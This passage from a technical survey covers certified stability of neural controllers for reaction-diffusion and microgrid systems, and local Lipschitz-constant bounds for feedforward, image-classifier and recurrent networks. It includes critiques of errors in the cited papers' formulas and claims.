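Later work adds that step. In November 2026, *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* applied the per-neuron scheme to a quantity that spreads along a line while a reaction amplifies it, with a tanh network setting its value at one end. An earlier paper on boundary control, *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025), had introduced an artificial box of states solely to get less conservative bounds. *Stability-Constrained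 Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, also from November 2026, applies the same kind of sector and Lyapunov condition to frequency control in small power grids.

The reaction–diffusion paper separates a profile along a line into infinitely many modes, each a fixed spatial pattern with its own amplitude. In the numerical example, the first two modes grow at rates of 20.0 and 0.3 per unit of time without control, while the third decays at a rate of 39.2 and later ones decay faster. The network takes only the first two amplitudes as input, limited to 2 and 30 in absolute value. IBP propagates this box through the network, and the SDP finds an ellipse inside it. Because time is continuous, the proof uses continuity rather than induction over time steps. V decreases while the state is in the ellipse, so the state cannot leave it.

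The command also excites the modes that the network does not read. The paper adds their weighted squares to the Lyapunov function with a factor γ, which puts a penalty proportional to γu² into the stability condition. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.25 enlarged the certified ellipse without changing the controller. With γ = 1, including the third mode also enlarged the ellipse, because it reduces the coefficient of γu² from 0.099 to 0.067.

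Much of this shrinkage seems avoidable. The modes do not influence one another directly, and the network uses only the first two, so the neglected modes cannot affect the retained ones. Once the first two amplitudes converge, the command fades and the stable modes decay as well. The proof is consistent with this, since it works for any positive γ and the penalty vanishes as γ approaches zero. However, a very small γ increases the constant in the guaranteed decay bound, which weakens the guarantee on how large the neglected modes may become before they decay.

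The paper shows the certified regions only in plots and does not repeat the SDP with ranges from another propagation method. With global sectors, the analysis would have certified no region, because two modes are unstable without control. The trained network takes an average of 8.33 microseconds to compute a command, compared with 17.3 milliseconds for the expert. The expert is a model predictive controller that solves an optimization problem for every command and must finish within a 20-millisecond sampling period.

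## Local Lipschitz constants from neuron-by-neuron slope bounds

The stability proofs compared every state with a single equilibrium. A Lipschitz constant compares every pair of inputs. It is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|

for all x and x′ in a region. The smallest such number is the network's local Lipschitz constant on that region, and the global constant covers all inputs. On a convex region, the local constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives. At a kink, where a ReLU network has no derivative, the limits of nearby gradients take its place, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so practical methods look for upper bounds.

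### A certified radius around an input

In the two-input network, a local Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the global one. The second-layer neuron receives s = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 3) − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At the point (−½, ½), s is 3. On a disc of radius up to 0.71 around this point, neuron 1 is active and neuron 3 is inactive, so s = x₁ + x₂ + 3 and the local constant is √2. A larger disc contains points where neuron 3 is active and s = 2x₂ + 3, which raises the constant to its global value of 2.

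Suppose safety requires s ≥ 2. The global constant guarantees this up to a distance of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 from the point. The local constant guarantees it up to the true limit, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, if the analysis covers a disc of that radius. With a disc of radius 0.3, the local constant guarantees safety only up to a distance of 0.3.

For a classifier, let m be the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. A difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L times the change in the input. If L(r) is a valid bound on the ball of radius r, the label therefore cannot change within a distance of

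min(r, m/(√2 L(r))).

Increasing r raises the first term but usually lowers the second, so it pays to try several radii.

### Slopes between any two points

A sector about one point is not enough for a Lipschitz constant. On [−1, 1], tanh lies in the sector [0.76, 1], but so does a function that jumps from 0.76 to 1 at z = 1, and such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant. The proof needs slope bounds α and β that hold between any two points of the neuron's range:

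(Δy − αΔz)(βΔz − Δy) ≥ 0,

where Δz and Δy are now differences between two runs of the network. The best α and β are the smallest and largest derivatives on the range. For ReLU they are the same as the local sectors: [1, 1] for an active neuron, [0, 0] for an inactive one and [0, 1] for an unstable one.

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls on both sides. On [l, u], the lower slope is therefore the derivative at the endpoint further from zero. The upper slope is 1 if the range contains zero, and otherwise the derivative at the nearer endpoint.

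| Range of z | Sector through the origin | Slope bounds |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.92, 1] | [0.79, 1] |
| [−1, 1] | [0.76, 1] | [0.42, 1] |
| [−3, 3] | [0.33, 1] | [0.01, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [0.33, 0.76] | [0.01, 0.42] |

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) prints a tanh formula that omits the special case for ranges containing zero. On [−1, 1] the formula makes both slopes 0.42, as if the neuron were linear, so a bound computed from it could be too low. The printed slopes for ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that equals γ(eᶻ − 1) for negative z, are also wrong. The paper gives γ as the lower slope on negative ranges, where the true slope is γeᶻ and can be much smaller. The ELU error matters more because several of the paper's experiments used ELU and none used tanh.

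### LipSDP, the global starting point

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and four co-authors introduced in 2019, adds up the slope constraints in the same way as DeepSDP adds up constraints on values. Each neuron gets a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and the method looks for the smallest L² for which

|Δf|² − L²|Δx|² + Σ_i λ_i(Δy_i − α_iΔz_i)(β_iΔz_i − Δy_i) ≤ 0

holds for all Δx and Δy. The biases cancel because only differences appear. For a network with one hidden layer, let W₁ and W₂ be its weight matrices, and let A, B and Λ be diagonal matrices of the lower slopes, upper slopes and multipliers. The condition is then the LMI

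[P, R; Rᵀ, S] ⪯ 0,

with P = −L²I − W₁ᵀAΛBW₁, R = ½W₁ᵀ(A + B)Λ and S = W₂ᵀW₂ − Λ. The global version uses the slopes [0, 1] for every ReLU or tanh neuron.

DeepSDP's pair constraints do not carry over to differences. If one ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −2 to 0, then Δz = 1 and Δy = 1 for the first, and Δz = 2 and Δy = 0 for the second. Inserting these differences into the pair constraint gives −2, which violates it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) keeps the multiplier matrix diagonal to avoid known counterexamples to the pair constraints. It also computes slopes from propagated ranges and uses the resulting LMI as a training constraint. The paper describes this constraint as global, but with local slopes it holds only for inputs within the propagated ranges.

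Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope bounds cannot loosen LipSDP's optimum, which is correct if the solver can choose new multipliers. In their proof, they claim this for every fixed set of multipliers, but that is false even for a single neuron. With slopes [0, 1], the best multiplier is 2 and gives L = 1. Narrowing the slopes to [0.5, 1] while keeping this multiplier raises L to 1.12, and changing the multiplier to 4 brings L back to 1.

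### One small problem per layer

ECLipsE-Gen-Local replaces the large SDP with a sequence of small ones and updates the neuron ranges as it solves them. It extends *ECLipsE*, a 2024 method by the same authors that splits the global LMI exactly into smaller conditions.

The link between layers is a "messenger matrix" M_i. For any two inputs in the region, the resulting difference Δy in layer i's post-activations satisfies

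ΔyᵀM_iΔy ≤ |Δx|².

M_i thus describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible change at that layer. Starting from M₀ = I, the method takes these steps at layer i:

1. For each neuron, with w its row of weights, compute ℓ = √(wᵀM_{i−1}⁻¹w). This is a Lipschitz constant for the neuron's pre-activation.
2. Run the centre of the input ball through the network to get the neuron's central value z_c. On a ball of radius r, its pre-activation lies within rℓ of z_c.
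3. Derive the neuron's slope bounds from this range.
4. Solve a small SDP for the layer's multipliers Λ. It maximizes c subject to M_i ⪰ cW_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}, which makes the next layer's pre-activations as insensitive to the input as possible.
5. Compute M_i = Λ − ¼Λ(A + B)W_iX⁻¹W_iᵀ(A + B)Λ, where X = M_{i−1} + W_iᵀAΛBW_i, and move on to the next layer.

After the last hidden layer, the bound L is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹W_Nᵀ, where W_N is the output layer's weight matrix. The ranges in step 2 are valid because they depend only on slopes established in earlier layers, and the first layer's ranges don't depend on any slopes.

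For given multipliers, checking the conditions layer by layer does not loosen the bound. The bound is looser than LipSDP's because step 4 chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, based only on the next layer, while LipSDP optimizes them all together. The benefit of choosing them separately is that computation grows linearly with depth.

The method handles neurons with known slopes separately because their multipliers can grow without limit, as in the lifted SDP. If every neuron in a layer has a known slope, the method multiplies that layer's weights into the next layer's. If only some do, it leaves those neurons out of the small SDP and gives them large but finite multipliers.

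Xu and Sivaranjani offer three versions. Acc uses one multiplier per neuron, and Fast uses one per layer. CF (for "closed form") needs no SDP. It replaces every lower slope by zero, so M_i = λI − ¼λ²BW_iM_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀB. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of BW_iM_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀB, choosing λ = 2/σ maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M_i, which is then 1/σ. However, with the lower slopes set to zero, CF can no longer use the fact that an active neuron is linear, unless its whole layer is linear.

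### Bounds on random networks

The first experiments used 20 random ReLU networks with five inputs, two outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. The input region was a ball of radius 1. The next table gives the bounds for four of these networks, with times in seconds on a laptop. LipSDP, ECLipsE and its closed-form version ECLipsE-Fast bound the global constant.

| Layers × width | Product of norms | LipSDP | ECLipsE | Local Acc | ECLipsE-Fast | Local CF |
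|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 24.3 | 3.77 (7.4) | 4.94 (4.8) | 4.57 (7.3) | 8.69 (0.01) | 7.89 (0.04) |
| 15 × 60 | 4,524 | 16.2 (101) | 32.0 (27) | 28.3 (41) | 130 (0.03) | 121 (0.20) |
| 20 × 40 | 5,187 | 3.19 (51) | 10.6 (23) | 0.17 (32) | 50.8 (0.03) | 42.8 (0.28) |
| 25 × 60 | 106,596 | 7.95 (417) | 34.2 (44) | 0.002 (36) | 270 (0.05) | 206 (0.31) |

Local Acc gave a tighter bound than global LipSDP in nine of the 20 networks, sometimes by a factor of thousands. In the other 11, LipSDP was tighter, so optimizing all the multipliers together helped more than using local slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani did not run LipSDP with local slopes, which would have combined both advantages.

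Comparing CF with ECLipsE-Fast best isolates the effect of the local slopes, because both use the same closed-form multipliers. CF, the local version, gave bounds that were 0% to 67% lower, with a median of 13%. It improves the bound only by reducing neurons' upper slopes, which for ReLU happens only at inactive neurons.

Acc's extreme results probably come from a feedback effect. A small ℓ gives a narrow range, which fixes the states of more neurons. The method can then treat more of the network as linear, which makes ℓ smaller in the next layer. Wide ranges have the opposite effect, and the error builds up with depth. Intersecting the ranges from step 2 with ranges from linear bound propagation would be valid and could make the feedback favourable in more networks, but Xu and Sivaranjani did not try it.

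They also tested 20 ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. The full LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit on these networks, so they split it into ten-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Acc's bound was below 0.01 on 12 networks. On the other eight, its bounds were 22% to 93% lower than ECLipsE's. On the largest network, Acc took 1,431 seconds, split LipSDP took 1,604 seconds on three parallel workers, and CF took 3.4 seconds. GLipSDP, another global method, gave a tighter bound than Acc on the 60-layer network with 60 neurons per layer (3.4 against 55), but it timed out on most of the wider networks.

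The ELU bounds from Acc and Fast may be invalid if the experiments used the misprinted slope formula. Readers can check this in the published code, *eclipse nn* on PyPI. The error does not affect CF when γ is at most 1, because CF sets the lower slopes to zero and the printed upper slopes are valid. On these networks, CF's bounds were 4% to 58% below ECLipsE-Fast's.

### How the gain shrinks as the region grows

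Xu and Sivaranjani measured the effect of the region's size by varying its radius from 1/3125 to 5 on three random networks with 128 neurons per layer. The networks used leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 instead of zero for negative inputs. The norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant at every radius.

| Radius | Acc, 5 layers | CF, 5 layers | Acc, 30 layers | Acc, 60 layers |
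|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm at centre | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
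| Product of norms | 67 | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

At the smallest radius, Acc matches the Jacobian norm on all three networks, so its bound is essentially exact. On the five-layer network, the bound is 52 times higher at radius 5. Not all of that increase is error, because a larger ball may contain points where the network is more sensitive. The bound changes abruptly on the deeper networks. For the 30-layer network, it falls by a factor of more than nine million as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. CF levels off at about 44 times the Jacobian norm on the five-layer network because it discards the lower slopes.

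Xu and Sivaranjani say that the bounds tighten monotonically as the ball shrinks, but in the 30-layer column Acc's bound rises slightly, from 0.00211 to 0.00221, when the radius falls from 1/125 to 1/625. Acc was also looser than ECLipsE on three of the small ReLU networks, despite its narrower slope bounds. Either the layer-by-layer choice of multipliers or solver failures, after which Acc falls back on a simpler version, could explain both results. A bound for a larger ball also holds on any smaller ball inside it, so the lower bound from the larger radius can be used for the smaller one.

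### Certified radii for trained image classifiers

Results on these random networks overstate what to expect in practice, because the networks' outputs barely depend on the input. Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with a penalty on the Jacobian's size. The table gives Fast's average bounds over 20 images, and the average certified radius for the regularized network.

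| Radius analyzed | Bound, ordinary training | Bound, regularized | Certified radius, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 0.0079 |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 0.0095 |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 0.0116 |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 0.0074 |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 0.0038 |

Choosing the best analysis radius for each image gives an average certified radius of 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the radius from the product of norms. Most of that gain does not depend on local slopes. At an analysis radius of ½, all 20 images have the same bound, which suggests that the slopes there are effectively global, and the certified radius is 3.94 times the one from the product. Analyzing smaller balls increases it by a further 56%. Intermediate radii would add a little more, because the certified radius of eight images was capped at the radius analyzed.

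Even the best average certified radius is small. An attack with a radius of ½, about 41 times larger, made the regularized network fail on only 4.25% of test images. Replacing W_N in the last step with the difference between two of its rows could tighten the certificates with little extra computation. This bounds the gap between two scores directly, and the bound never exceeds √2 L.

A certificate around one image also needs only the slopes of lines from each neuron's central value, as in the stability analysis, rather than slopes between every pair of points. The range of these slopes can be narrower even for an unstable ReLU neuron. If its central value is −1 and its range is [−3, 1], these slopes are at most ½, whereas the Lipschitz analysis has to allow slopes up to 1. The result would bound how far the output can move from its value at that image, instead of giving a Lipschitz constant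 for the whole ball.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) propagates linear bounds through the Jacobian instead of solving SDPs, and can tighten those bounds by branch and bound. Xu and Sivaranjani did not include it in their comparison.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, measured what local slopes add to a full SDP. Their networks update the state by

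h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

and compute the output as a linear function of h_t. Unrolling N steps turns this into a feedforward network with N layers that share their weights. The method, RNN-SDP, applies LipSDP to the unrolled network and treats the initial state as an input alongside the sequence. This matters in control applications that restart the network often, because an error in the initial state then has little time to fade.

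To obtain local slopes, the method assumes that every input and every entry of the initial state lies in [−1, 1]. IBP through the unrolled network then gives each neuron a range at each step, and the SDP uses the slope bounds for that range. One SDP bounds only the final output, so a guarantee for the whole sequence requires one SDP for each length up to N.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks, keeping the norm of W_h below 1 so that old errors fade. They used gradient ascent to search for the most sensitive pair of inputs, which gives a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. With global slopes, RNN-SDP's bound was on average less than 1% above this limit for one step, and about 30% above it for long sequences.

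Local slopes reduced the bound by an average of only 1.1%, with reductions of 0.8% for sequences of up to 10 steps, 1.2% for 10 to 50 steps and 1.3% for 50 to 100. Hamelbeck and Schiffer concluded that this was too little to justify giving up a globally valid bound. According to them, the effect is small because the most sensitive inputs lie near zero, where tanh is steepest. For a range that contains zero, only the lower slope improves, which helps mainly when the contributions of several neurons partly cancel.

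The input region was also the network's whole normal operating range, where Xu and Sivaranjani's results suggest that local slopes help least. A controller that restarts from a measured state could use a much narrower range for the initial state, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer did not test this. They don't report the size of the hidden state or any running times, so it is unclear how much more computation the extra 1.1% took, though it was probably little because local slopes add no multipliers to the SDP.
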